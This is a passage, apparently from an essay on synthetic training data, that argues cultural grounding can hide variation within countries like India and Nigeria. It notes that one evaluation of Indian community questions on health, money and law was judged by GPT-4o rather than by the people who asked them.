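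Grounding can also hide variation within a culture. SCALE assigned one main language to each country, which poorly fits India or Nigeria. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* page lists 21 million personas for India, but only in Hindi and Indian English. A single article, dictionary or informant usually represents one version of a practice, and generating more text from it repeats that version.

The usual tests make these gaps hard to see because they reward factual knowledge. A student could know when a festival takes place and still give bad advice to someone whose family is arguing over how to celebrate it. Chitale and colleagues came closest to testing everyday usefulness, with 4,399 questions from Indian communities about health, education, money and law. One was how to check whether a man who demands documents is really a government official.

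The best version of Updesh won 71% of its comparisons on these questions, and the next best dataset, which also draws partly on Indian Wikipedia pages, won 67%. These results are encouraging for local grounding, but GPT-4o chose the winners, rather than the people who had asked the questions.
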